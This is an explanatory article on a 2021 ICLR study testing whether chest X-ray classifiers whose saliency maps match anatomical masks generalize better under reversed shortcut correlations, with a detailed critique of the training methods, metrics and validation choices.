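# Saliency maps and out-of-domain generalization: the chest X-ray study by Viviano and colleagues (ICLR 2021)

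## Why would a better saliency map be expected to mean better generalization?

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to ignore everything outside a marked region. They checked whether classifiers that relied on the right part of the image also did better on data unlike their training data. These classifiers did better on an artificial task with simple shapes, but not reliably on two chest X-ray tasks, although some of the training methods did raise test performance.

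The result surprised the researchers, who worked at the Montreal institute Mila and the company Imagia. It went against reasoning that was common in medical imaging and that they had shared at first.

### Shortcuts and shifted data

The classifiers are neural networks that take in an image's pixels and return a score for a label, such as "pneumonia". Training adjusts the network's weights until the scores fit a set of labelled examples, but it doesn't specify which part of the image makes the label true. Suppose that technicians at one hospital place a distinctive metal token in the corner of every X-ray, and that this hospital also supplies most of the pneumonia cases in the training set. The token then predicts pneumonia in those data, and it is probably much easier to detect than a faint cloudiness in the lung. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general is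 called a shortcut, and learning to depend on one is called shortcut learning.

A shortcut does no visible harm as long as new images come from the same source as the training images. It becomes a problem under a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data (Viviano and colleagues call this "covariate shift"). At a hospital that uses different tokens, for example, the pneumonia network would lose part of the basis for its scores.

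Researchers usually measure how much a shortcut hurts performance with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For pneumonia, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank healthy patients above sick ones, which can happen when a feature associated with disease in the training data is associated with its absence in the test data.

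Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so its figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885), but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

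The pooled AUC of 0.931 overstated how well the network detected pneumonia. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled figure could exceed both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH, so if we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the hospital alone gives the right order roughly 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

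Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. They also built five training cohorts of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. Because the researchers varied the correlation themselves, this is the best evidence in the study that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia when that helped.

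Networks trained on data from only one hospital lost accuracy when moved between NIH and Mount Sinai, but showed no significant loss in Indiana.

### From heatmaps to a diagnosis

Because an AUC can show that a model fails elsewhere but not why, researchers turned to saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input image influences a model's output. The simplest kind is the input gradient. If ŷ is the network's score for "pneumonia" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the saliency of that pixel is |∂ŷ/∂xᵢ|, the size of the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel. A pixel appears bright on the map if brightening it slightly in the input image would change the score a lot. A network that depends on the metal token should therefore produce a map with a bright spot in the corner.

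Other methods take the derivative or the activations at a deeper layer of the network, which gives a coarser picture. Pasa, Golkov and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization*, tried both input gradients and a coarser method on tuberculosis X-rays. A radiologist on the team found that the input-gradient maps highlighted visibly diseased areas in many cases. But the maps they discuss, including one from a healthy patient, also all highlighted the edges between the lungs and the organs in the middle of the chest. So some bright areas on such a map may have little to do with disease.

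Zech's essay on the same work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, includes the kind of images that made saliency maps persuasive. A network trained to find enlarged hearts in NIH images put high values on the heart, but also on the word PORTABLE printed on the film and on the marker for the patient's left side. In one pneumonia image, the bottom edge gave the strongest support for the diagnosis, while two of the most suspicious patches of lung counted against it. The network still ranked that patient in the top few percent for risk.

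Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington's Allen School found more examples in networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The Allen School (2021) reported that the networks' accuracy fell by half on images from an outside source. The networks' saliency maps emphasized side markers, image corners and the diaphragm, in addition to the lungs or instead of them.

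Such cases suggest that a map that is bright outside the relevant anatomy is a sign of a shortcut. It is easy to then assume the reverse, that a map that is bright inside the anatomy is a sign of a sound model. *COVID-Net* (Wang, Lin and Wong, 2020) used an explanation method on its network this way, to "validate that it is making decisions based on relevant information". The network could easily have learned a shortcut, because all the X-rays of patients without pneumonia came from one public collection, while the COVID-19 cases came from four others. The Allen School's account lists COVID-Net among the faulty models.

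Neither half of the rule is logically guaranteed. Zech points out in an essay that a network that reads the PORTABLE label may work quite well at a new hospital, because doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients too ill to leave their beds. The network would have a bad saliency map but still generalize decently, though a doctor would have little use for such a network.

The reverse failure, where the saliency map looks right but the network relies on a confounder, is more worrying. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into a grid of 49 cells and found that, on average, about 36 cells were each enough for the hospital-identifying network to predict the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners and the metal tokens contributed most, but nearly every part of the image helped identify the hospital. A pneumonia network could in principle use hospital-specific features within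 the lungs themselves, and its map would then look flawless.

### Two claims that are easy to merge

Testing the rule requires a standard for where the evidence should be. A mask, such as a radiologist's outline of a patch of pneumonia, provides that standard by marking the image region that is supposed to contain the relevant evidence. When researchers use a mask during training to specify where the model's evidence should lie, the mask serves as an attribution prior.

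The mask can also be used to grade a saliency map. Viviano and colleagues call saliency good when the map agrees strongly with the mask. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a mask covers 1,000 pixels and contains 500 of the map's 1,000 brightest pixels, the IoU is 500/1,500, or one third.

One might believe that training a network with masks will make it generalize better. One might also believe that the match between a network's saliency map and the mask can be used to judge how well that network generalizes.

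Whether training with masks improves generalization is a separate question from whether saliency maps can be used to predict which networks will generalize. Training with masks might help for a reason unrelated to where the evidence lies in the image. In 2019, Viviano and colleagues suggested that penalties on the saliency map may simply add useful noise to training, much as blanking out random patches of the images does. Saliency maps could also be a good test of finished networks even if nobody knew how to train with masks.

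Four of the five researchers had already committed themselves on training. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, penalized networks for saliency outside the outline of a tumor or organ, using small sets of 64 or 128 scans, and reported that this improved test accuracy by 1–3%. Their figures are less tidy than that. The average AUC over 20 seeds (training runs with different random starting points) changed as follows:

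| Task | Without masks | With masks |
|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| Pancreas tumor | 0.776 | 0.783 |
| Heart | 0.864 | 0.877 |
| Brain tumor | 0.826 | 0.798 |

The drop on brain tumors is the largest of the four differences relative to the spread between seeds. The paper also did not compare the quality of the maps with the AUC, so even its successes have no bearing on diagnosis.

If both beliefs were right, networks trained with masks in the later experiments would have a higher IoU than the baseline, which was the same network trained on labels alone. They would also have a higher AUC when the misleading correlation in the training data was reversed at test time. Across all the training runs, AUC would rise with IoU. Viviano and colleagues expected this. They hypothesized that masks would lead the networks to use the correct anatomy, "as a doctor would", and so to generalize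 better.

### The paper's first version

The team had already expressed doubts in October 2019, when it posted a first version of the paper titled *Underwhelming Generalization Improvements From Controlling Feature Attribution*. That version compared GradMask with a new method, ActDiff, which encourages a network to form the same internal features whether or not the image includes the area outside the mask.

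On liver and heart scans, ActDiff moved a standard network's saliency maps onto the correct anatomy, but test AUC did not rise above the baseline. GradMask moved the maps less consistently but raised AUC. On pancreas scans, both methods spread the maps broadly across the anatomy. GradMask improved on the baseline there, both alone and combined with ActDiff, but the researchers found no clear reason for this in the maps.

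The same version included a small chest X-ray experiment on emphysema, a lung disease, with 998 training images from NIH and the Spanish collection PadChest. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, and in the test set, 90% came from NIH. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0.44 under this reversal, compared with 0.70 when disease and hospital were unrelated. Both methods raised the score, but only ActDiff got above 0.5, the level of chance. Yet ActDiff's maps showed strong influence from outside the lungs, while GradMask, which generalized worse, had more of its saliency inside them.

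The researchers' explanation was that the difference between the hospitals is probably present in almost every pixel, so no mask can remove it. That fits what Zech and colleagues had found with their grid, although the emphysema experiment was too small to settle much.

The rewritten paper appeared in 2021 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. It replaced emphysema with enlarged hearts, which allowed 5,542 training images, added a pneumonia task and compared more training methods. The authors now reported that training with masks does help when the test data differ from the training data, but they still doubted the saliency maps.

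## How did the study test the link?

To test whether well-placed saliency maps and good generalization go together, Viviano and colleagues built three tasks using images with a known shortcut that would mislead the network at test time. They trained networks on each task in six ways, then measured each network's AUC on the test images and the IoU between its saliency maps and the masks.

### Three tasks with a reversible shortcut

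In the synthetic task, a network has to tell images with one cross from images with two. The crosses vary in size, and a box in one of the bottom corners provides a shortcut. In the training images, the box is always on the right when there are two crosses and on the left when there is one. The researchers swapped the corners in the validation images, used to choose settings, and in the test images, used for the final scores. A network that relied only on the box would therefore get an AUC of 1 in training and 0 at test. The mask covers the crosses, and the box lies entirely outside it. The 2019 version of the task had 500 training images, plus 128 each for validation and testing.

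The site task is to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the sick patients come from one collection and 90% of the healthy patients come from the other. These proportions are reversed in the validation and test images. Half of the patients are sick, and each collection supplies half of the images.

The collection alone is thus a strong clue. A rule that ranks the training patients by collection has an AUC of 0.90 (81% of pairs are in the right order, plus half of the 18% that tie). On the test images, the same rule has an AUC of 0.10.

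In the view task, the network has to detect pneumonia, and the clue is the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually passes from back to front through a standing patient, but technicians often X-ray patients from front to back when they are too ill to leave the bed. The images come from a challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which reused X-rays from NIH. The split is again 90 to 10 and reverses after training, so a network that recognized only the view would also get 0.90 in training and 0.10 at test.

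Some of the same researchers later described the sampling tool behind such experiments in *TorchXRayVision* (2021), a paper on their software library for chest X-rays. The user supplies two sets of images and a ratio r. The tool draws training images at the ratio r and validation and test images at 1 − r, and it returns the same number of images whatever the ratio. At r = 0.5 the correlation disappears. Both X-ray tasks also have a version without the correlation, which shows how hard the disease is to detect without a shortcut.

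The two X-ray tasks use very different masks. In the site task, the mask is a circle that hides the edges of the image, where the average PadChest and NIH images differ most visibly. The circle leaves the heart, the lungs and much else in view, so a saliency map can agree well with this mask without picking out the heart. In the view task, the masks are boxes that annotators drew around cloudy patches of lung. These boxes are much closer to what a doctor would look at.

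Neither X-ray mask isolates the shortcut the way the synthetic one does. The direction of the beam changes the whole image, including the area inside a pneumonia box, and Zech and colleagues had found that differences between hospitals are not confined to the edges. The X-ray tasks are therefore more realistic, but they test the masks and the saliency maps at the same time.

### Six ways to train

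The baseline network minimizes only the usual classification loss, L. L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so it is large when the network is confidently wrong. The other five methods also use the masks during training, but at test time every network receives ordinary images.

In the simplest method, **Masked**, the researchers shuffle the pixels outside the mask in each training image. This destroys any shapes there but keeps the overall mix of bright and dark. The network trains only on these altered images. One weakness is that the images contain no intact shortcuts, so the network never learns to ignore shortcuts.

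**ActDiff.** This method shows the network both versions of each image and penalizes it for representing them differently. In the 2019 version of the paper, the full loss is

L + λ · (1/n) Σₗ ‖oₗ(x̃) − oₗ(x)‖₂

x is the intact image, and x̃ is the same image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The network has n layers, and oₗ(x) is the list of numbers that layer l computes for x, before negative numbers are set to zero. The double bars with the subscript 2 mean ordinary distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to L. Only the intact images enter the classification loss. If the box in the synthetic task changes what a layer computes, oₗ(x) and oₗ(x̃) differ and the penalty grows.

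However, shuffling does not change the average brightness outside the mask, so a network that used average brightness to tell hospitals apart would receive little or no penalty.

**Adversarial.** A second network, the discriminator, receives the classifier's internal features and learns to tell whether they came from an intact or a masked image. The classifier is trained to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart. ActDiff trains the classifier to match features image by image, while the adversarial method only trains it to make the two groups of features similar overall. The adversarial method is also harder to tune, because the discriminator has its own learning rate (the size of each training step) and the researchers must decide how often to update it. They chose two discriminator updates for each classifier update in the site task, and ten in the view task.

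**GradMask.** ActDiff and the adversarial method never calculate a saliency map. They act on the network's internal representations, and any change in the map is a side effect. GradMask acts on the map itself. The version that the study used minimizes

L + λ · ‖(1 − m) · ∂|ŷ₁ − ŷ₀|/∂x‖₂

The mask m is 1 for pixels inside the marked region and 0 for pixels outside it, so multiplying by (1 − m) keeps only the part of the map outside the region. The scores for "sick" and "healthy" are ŷ₁ and ŷ₀, and the derivative measures how much each pixel of x affects the gap between them. Simpson and colleagues first proposed the penalty with ŷ₁ alone. They then added the version with the gap because they saw no reason to penalize a pixel that changes both scores equally and so doesn't help separate the classes.

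**Right for the Right Reasons (RRR).** This is an older penalty on the saliency map, from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. In the notation used here, and leaving out a routine penalty on large weights, their loss is

L + λ · Σᵢ [(1 − mᵢ) · ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂xᵢ]²

Here i indexes the pixels, k indexes the classes, and pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. Otherwise the method works like GradMask. It takes a derivative for each pixel and pushes the derivatives for pixels outside the mask toward zero.

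Because of the logarithms, though, the derivative in the RRR penalty for two classes equals (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the score gap ŷ₁ − ŷ₀, where p is the predicted probability of disease. The factor (1 − 2p) is zero when p = 0.5 and close to 1 in size when p is near 0 or 1. RRR therefore penalizes reliance on the background mostly in images where the network's prediction is confident, while GradMask does so regardless of confidence.

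Ross and colleagues had good reason to expect such a penalty to help generalization. They put a gray patch in a corner of images of handwritten digits. The patch's shade indicated the digit in training but was random at test, and an ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. Adding the penalty overcame this problem. As in the synthetic task, the shortcut was in a separate part of the image that a mask could cover.

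Both map penalties lower saliency outside the mask but don't raise it inside. Ross and colleagues chose this design because nobody knows in advance how large the derivative of a relevant pixel should be. A network can therefore reduce the GradMask penalty without relying on different pixels. If all its scores shrink to a tenth of their size, so do the derivatives, and the penalty falls by 90%. The rankings of patients and pixels stay the same, so neither AUC nor IoU changes. The classification loss partly counteracts this shrinking because it is lower for confident correct answers.

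The paper does not specify how the researchers masked healthy X-rays in the view task. Of the 26,684 images in the RSNA collection, 6,012 have a marked area and 20,672 have none. The *TorchXRayVision* library leaves the mask entry empty for images without a marked area, so the training code has to fill in something. If healthy images stayed intact while sick ones had their surroundings shuffled, a network trained with the Masked method could diagnose pneumonia by detecting the shuffling. If the code instead treated a healthy image as lying wholly outside the mask, ActDiff would push the network to represent a healthy chest like a scrambled one. For RRR, the researchers could have followed Ross and colleagues, who apply no penalty to images without annotations.

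### How the researchers graded the maps

All the networks in the 2021 paper are versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. Because the standard design gave noisier and less specific maps, the researchers shrank the filters in the first layer from 7 × 7 pixels to 3 × 3, moved them one pixel at a time instead of two, and removed a step that keeps only the largest value in each neighborhood. These changes make blurry maps a less likely explanation for a poor IoU, but they also make the networks slightly less typical of those that other medical imaging groups use.

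The researchers ran each training method with 10 seeds, which gave 60 networks for every version of a task. They then calculated saliency in three ways, because a disagreement with the mask might otherwise come from the saliency method used.

The first saliency method was the input gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel changes the model's score. This can be misleading when a metal token has already pushed the pneumonia score close to its maximum. Making the token slightly brighter may then barely change the score, so the token looks unimportant even though it raised the score.

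Integrated gradients get around this by following the score along a path from a reference image x′, for example a black one, to the real image x. The saliency of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂ŷ/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes gradually from the reference x′ to x, and the integral averages the derivative over that transition. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the scores of x and x′, so a pixel's value still includes any increase in the score it caused early in the transition. The paper's main comparison of IoU and AUC uses this method.

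Occlusion needs no derivatives. It covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes.

A saliency map gives every pixel a number, while a mask only marks each pixel as inside or outside. To compare them, the researchers kept only the map's highest-ranked pixels, as many as the mask contains. For example, if the mask covers 20 cells of a 100-cell image, they would keep the map's top 20 cells. If half of those lie inside the mask, the two share 10 cells and together cover 30, so the IoU is 10/30, or 0.33.

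A map with no relation to the mask still gets some overlap by luck. Suppose the mask covers a fraction f of the image. The map also keeps a fraction f, and if its pixels are scattered at random, a fraction f of them will fall inside the mask. The overlap is then f² of the image and the combined area is 2f − f², so the IoU by chance is about

f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f)

For the mask of 20 cells, this is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11.

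The IoU expected by chance rises steeply with the size of the mask. A small pneumonia box that covers 5% of an image has a chance level of 0.03. A circle that just touches all four edges of a square image would cover 79% of it and have a chance level of 0.65. Even the worst possible map would score 0.57 with such a circle, because the area outside it is too small to hold all the highlighted pixels. An IoU of 0.6 would therefore be excellent for the box but worse than random for the circle, so IoU values are only comparable between networks on the same task.

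A score above chance is also weak evidence that a network has found the disease. Many masks lie near the middle of the image, so a network that always responds to the middle can score above chance.

### Settings chosen on shifted data

Every method has settings that someone must choose, above all the learning rate and λ. Viviano, in *saliency-red-herring*, the public code for the paper, describes a Bayesian search, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. The researchers picked the settings with the highest validation AUC, and they used the same measure to decide which moment in a training run to keep. The search for λ ran from 0.0001 to 10 and ended at these values in the tasks with a shortcut:

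| Method | Synthetic task | Site task | View task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActDiff | 0.115 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial | 10 | 0.0193 | 10 |
| GradMask | 0.203 | 0.385 | 6.57 |
| RRR | 7.56 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The values in different rows are not comparable because the penalties have different scales. But for RRR, the search chose the bottom of the range on both X-ray tasks, so it found no benefit in a stronger penalty. In the view task, it also chose the same learning rate for RRR as for the baseline, so the RRR network was probably almost equivalent to a second baseline network unless its gradients were very large. Ross and colleagues had mostly used a λ of 1,000 on their own data to give the penalty about the same weight as the classification loss.

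The validation images already had the reversed correlation. In the site task, for example, the researchers chose the λ that worked best on patients for whom the link between hospital and disease was the opposite of the one in training. Viviano and colleagues argue that this was necessary. If the validation images have the same shortcut as the training images, a network that exploits it gets an excellent validation score, so the search would tend to select settings that let the network keep using it. They recommend drawing validation data from a different environment, and note that one needn't know exactly how it differs.

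This is reasonable advice, but the study's validation set was more helpful than data from an arbitrary second hospital would be, because it had the same 10 to 90 split as the test set. The resulting AUCs show what each method can achieve when its user has validation data that closely resemble the test data. Someone with such data could also measure the drop in AUC directly, and would have less need for a saliency map as a warning.

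The baseline had the same advantage, because its learning rate and stopping point were also chosen using the reversed data, so the comparison between methods is fair in that respect. The researchers also ran a check with 5 seeds in which the validation images kept the 90 to 10 split of the training set, and test AUC was poor for every method. In this check they set λ to 1 for every penalty, because they had no shifted data to tune it on, but they kept the other settings from the original search, which had used data with the correlation reversed.

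## What did the study find, and do its numbers support the conclusion?

On the synthetic task, better saliency maps accompanied better generalization, as Viviano and colleagues had expected. On the X-ray tasks, several training methods raised AUC and some improved the maps, but the two gains did not reliably occur together. The numbers support this description, but they give weaker support to the researchers' resulting doubt about using saliency maps to diagnose poor generalization. Some results in the appendix also give reason to doubt the largest AUC gain.

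### Crosses and boxes

In the 2019 version of the paper, the ResNet baseline learned the synthetic shortcut completely, with an AUC of 1.00 on the training images and 0.00 on images with the box in the opposite corner. ActDiff raised the AUC on the second set to 1.00 and moved the saliency from the box to the crosses. In the 2021 version, ActDiff, the adversarial method and Masked all solved the task. GradMask and RRR, which penalize the saliency map directly, were more sensitive to their settings. Across all training runs, networks with a higher IoU also had a higher AUC.

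The 2019 results also depend heavily on when training stops. After 500 epochs (passes through the training data), the Masked networks averaged 0.73. When the researchers instead kept the epoch with the best validation AUC, the average on test images was 0.96. The same rule raised the baseline from 0.00 to 0.50 because it picked the first epoch, when the network had not yet learned the shortcut or anything useful.

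### The two X-ray tasks

The table gives averages over 10 seeds, with the correlation reversed at test time. The IoU values come from integrated gradients, and ± marks one standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | Site task AUC | Site task IoU | View task AUC | View task IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.02 |
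| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.08 |

Masked had the highest AUC on the site task, 0.77, with an IoU of only 0.38. The baseline's average saliency map emphasized a shoulder, which is irrelevant to heart size. ActDiff and GradMask moved the emphasis away from the shoulder, but Masked increased that emphasis and still generalized best. This is probably the clearest evidence for the researchers' doubts. The adversarial method did not beat the baseline on this task, and RRR did worse, at 0.57 ± 0.09.

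The baseline scored 0.93 when disease and hospital were unrelated, so the shortcut lowered its score by 0.23. None of the methods came close to recovering that loss, and Masked recovered less than a third of it.

On the view task, the baseline's AUC of 0.20 means that it gave the patient with pneumonia the higher score in only one pair out of five. It had learned to associate one view with pneumonia, but in the test images that view mostly goes with the absence of pneumonia. Suppose a network always ranks patients by view first, and within each view detects pneumonia as well as the baseline did without a shortcut (an AUC of 0.76). It would correctly order the 1% of pairs where only the patient with pneumonia has the view it associates with the disease, and 76% of the 18% of pairs where both patients have the same view. Its AUC would be about 0.15, only slightly worse than the real baseline's.

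ActDiff made the largest gain in the study, from 0.20 to 0.68, while its IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The researchers report a minor increase in IoU in their text, but their table shows a decrease. The sentence may be left over from an earlier draft, in which IoU rose from 0.13 to 0.15 and was apparently calculated from input gradients. Whether ActDiff improved the saliency map therefore seems to depend on how one calculates the map.

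GradMask improved both AUC and IoU in both X-ray tasks. Viviano and colleagues give it little credit on the view task because its AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing. But 0.5 isn't a natural dividing line when the test reverses a correlation, because a network that partly detects pneumonia and partly relies on the view can easily score about 0.5. GradMask's score is about halfway between the baseline's 0.20 and the 0.76 that the baseline reached without a shortcut.

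The draft's conclusion also includes the claim that the methods hurt generalization when there is no shift, which is true of some of them. On the view task without a correlation, Masked scored 0.50, ActDiff 0.60 and the adversarial method 0.65, against 0.76 for the baseline. GradMask and RRR both scored 0.75, a negligible loss. On the site task, GradMask scored 0.94, RRR 0.93, the adversarial method 0.92, and ActDiff 0.63 with a very large spread of 0.20.

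### How much follows from a weak link?

The study shows that a training method can raise AUC under a reversed correlation without improving the IoU, and that the method with the best maps doesn't necessarily have the best AUC. It doesn't show how these networks would perform at an unseen hospital, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

The site task is weak evidence against a link. ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures there, and even Masked had a slightly higher IoU than the baseline. The two rankings didn't match, since the method with the smallest gain in IoU had the largest gain in AUC. But the three methods' AUCs span only 0.04, so their order is not strong evidence. ActDiff's AUC gain of 0.03 and GradMask's of 0.04 are around one standard deviation between seeds. With 10 seeds per method, they are about 1.6 and 2.2 times their standard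 errors, so ActDiff's gain could easily be chance and GradMask's is borderline.

On the view task, the methods differ more in AUC but hardly at all in their maps. An IoU of 0.08 means roughly 15% of a map's highlighted pixels were inside the pneumonia boxes, and an IoU of 0.02 means roughly 4%. If the boxes cover a tenth of the image, a random map would have an IoU of about 0.05. All three methods in the table therefore had poor maps under the shift. ActDiff's result suggests that a network can do fairly well on this test with a poor map. We can't learn from this task whether a network with a good map would do well, because hardly any network had one.

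The draft also includes a comparison that favors the maps. People usually inspect a saliency map to find out whether an ordinarily trained network has learned a shortcut, not to compare training methods such as ActDiff and GradMask. On the view task, the baseline's IoU was 0.26 ± 0.03 when disease and view were unrelated and 0.13 ± 0.01 when they were correlated. All six methods had a lower IoU with the correlation than without it, and the baseline's average map shifted toward the abdomen and shoulders. So the maps changed in the expected direction when a shortcut was available. The two versions of the task use different samples of patients, which may account for some of the change. A hospital would also rarely have a version of its network trained without the shortcut to compare with.

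The maps look less useful for single patients. The researchers averaged the maps for the images each network classified correctly and, separately, for those it got wrong. The two averages were obviously different on the synthetic task, but there was no obvious pattern on the X-ray tasks.

If the link between IoU and AUC really is weak, there are three possible reasons:

- The maps may be inaccurate. Integrated gradients might highlight pixels that matter little to the network and miss others that matter a lot.
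- The shortcut may lie inside the mask. If the heart itself looks slightly different in PadChest and NIH images, a network can look at the heart and still be identifying the hospital.
- The shortcut may have no location. Contrast and texture run through the whole image, and a map of where the evidence lies can't show that the evidence is contrast.

A better way of calculating saliency would help in the first case, but in the other two even a perfectly accurate map could look reassuring when the network relies on a shortcut.

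The experiments can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows which features the networks used on the X-ray tasks. On the synthetic task, the researchers knew because they had put the shortcut in a corner themselves, and the maps worked. That makes it hard to explain the X-ray results by faulty maps alone, though a method that works on simple shapes could still fail on X-rays.

In the published abstract, Viviano and colleagues lean toward the last two explanations. They suggest that the cause of a network's poor generalization need not be in any particular part of the image, and they question the value of both masks and saliency maps. This is more careful than the draft's conclusion, where they doubt the validity of saliency maps for diagnosis because AUC improved when saliency did not. If the shortcut has no location, masks were the wrong tool for removing it, and the experiment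 provides little evidence about shortcuts that do have a location, such as a metal token.

### A penalty too small to matter

Most of the limitations the researchers acknowledge in the appendix concern tuning. One is that ActDiff did worse than the baseline when there was no shift. This shouldn't happen if the search can choose a penalty weight λ small enough to make ActDiff an ordinary network. They suspected that the smallest value they had allowed, 0.0001, was still too large, so they repeated the search with values down to 10⁻¹⁶.

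On the site task without a correlation, the search chose a λ of 10⁻¹⁶, and ActDiff matched the baseline's AUC of 0.93. On the view task without a correlation, it chose a λ of about 10⁻¹⁵, but ActDiff's AUC was 0.61, far below the baseline's 0.76.

The result with the shortcut is even stranger, because ActDiff kept its advantage with almost none of the penalty that defines it. The new search set λ to 9.26 × 10⁻¹³ for the view task, more than a trillion times smaller than the original 1.6. ActDiff's AUC was 0.71 ± 0.04, as good as before and far above the baseline's 0.20.

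Viviano and colleagues suspect that even a tiny λ makes the penalty very strong on this task because the pneumonia masks are small. They add that the search is difficult with a fixed computing budget.

The first part of this explanation is hard to believe, because the penalty is so small that it can hardly affect the training. This is an inference from the published numbers, not an argument the researchers make themselves. The penalty measures the distance between a network's internal values for an intact image and for its shuffled copy. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the first layer of this ResNet-18, with the standard 64 filters, computes about 3.2 million values. If shuffling changed every one of them by 10, the distance would be about 18,000. Multiplied by λ, that adds less than 0.00000002 to the loss, while the classification loss of a network that guesses is about 0.69.

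Something else must then explain why these networks differ from the baseline, and it may be the learning rate. The wide search yielded a rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 600 times lower than the baseline's rate of about 0.01. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) found that large learning rates made image classifiers rely more on shortcuts, which would fit this explanation. But *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports the opposite in its title, so the general direction of the effect is unsettled.

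The baseline's search covered the same range of learning rates. At a low enough rate, a network learns almost nothing in 100 epochs and should score about 0.5, so a search for the highest validation AUC should have selected such a rate over settings that score 0.20. Perhaps the search was too short to find one. If so, the baseline on the view task is weaker than it needed to be, and every method's gain over it is inflated.

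Another possible explanation is batch normalization, a standard part of ResNet-18 that rescales the values in each layer by their average and spread. In training it uses the current batch of images, and at test time it uses running averages saved from training. ActDiff also passes shuffled images through the network. If the code lets these shuffled images update the running averages, they change the network's behavior at test time whatever the value of λ. The effect would be larger on the view task, where almost the whole image lies outside the mask, than on the site task, where the circle leaves most of the chest intact. This matches the pattern in the wide search. Anyone with the public code could test the explanation by leaving the shuffled images out of the averages.

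### The choice of validation data

The most likely explanation for much of ActDiff's gain, though, is that the researchers chose the settings and the best of 100 epochs using validation images with the reversed correlation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) call this "oracle" selection and don't accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods. When they report oracle results, they limit each method to 20 settings and train every network for a fixed number of steps, so they can't pick the best epoch.

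Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, also consider such access to the test environment unrealistic. In their experiments with artificial shifts, they set the correlation in the validation data to a value between those in the training and test data. They cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's earlier finding that most gains on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose color is a misleading clue, disappear without oracle selection.

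Viviano and colleagues saw much the same result on the view task in their own check with unreversed validation images. The table shows the test AUC in the main experiment, in this check, and when disease and view were unrelated throughout.

| Method | Reversed validation data | Unreversed validation data | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |
| Masked | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
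| ActDiff | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |
| RRR | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

ActDiff lost its gain and ended up slightly below the baseline. The researchers blame the lack of shifted data with which to choose λ. But ActDiff's λ had only changed from 1.6 to 1, so for ActDiff on this task, λ seems to have mattered much less than the choice of epoch.

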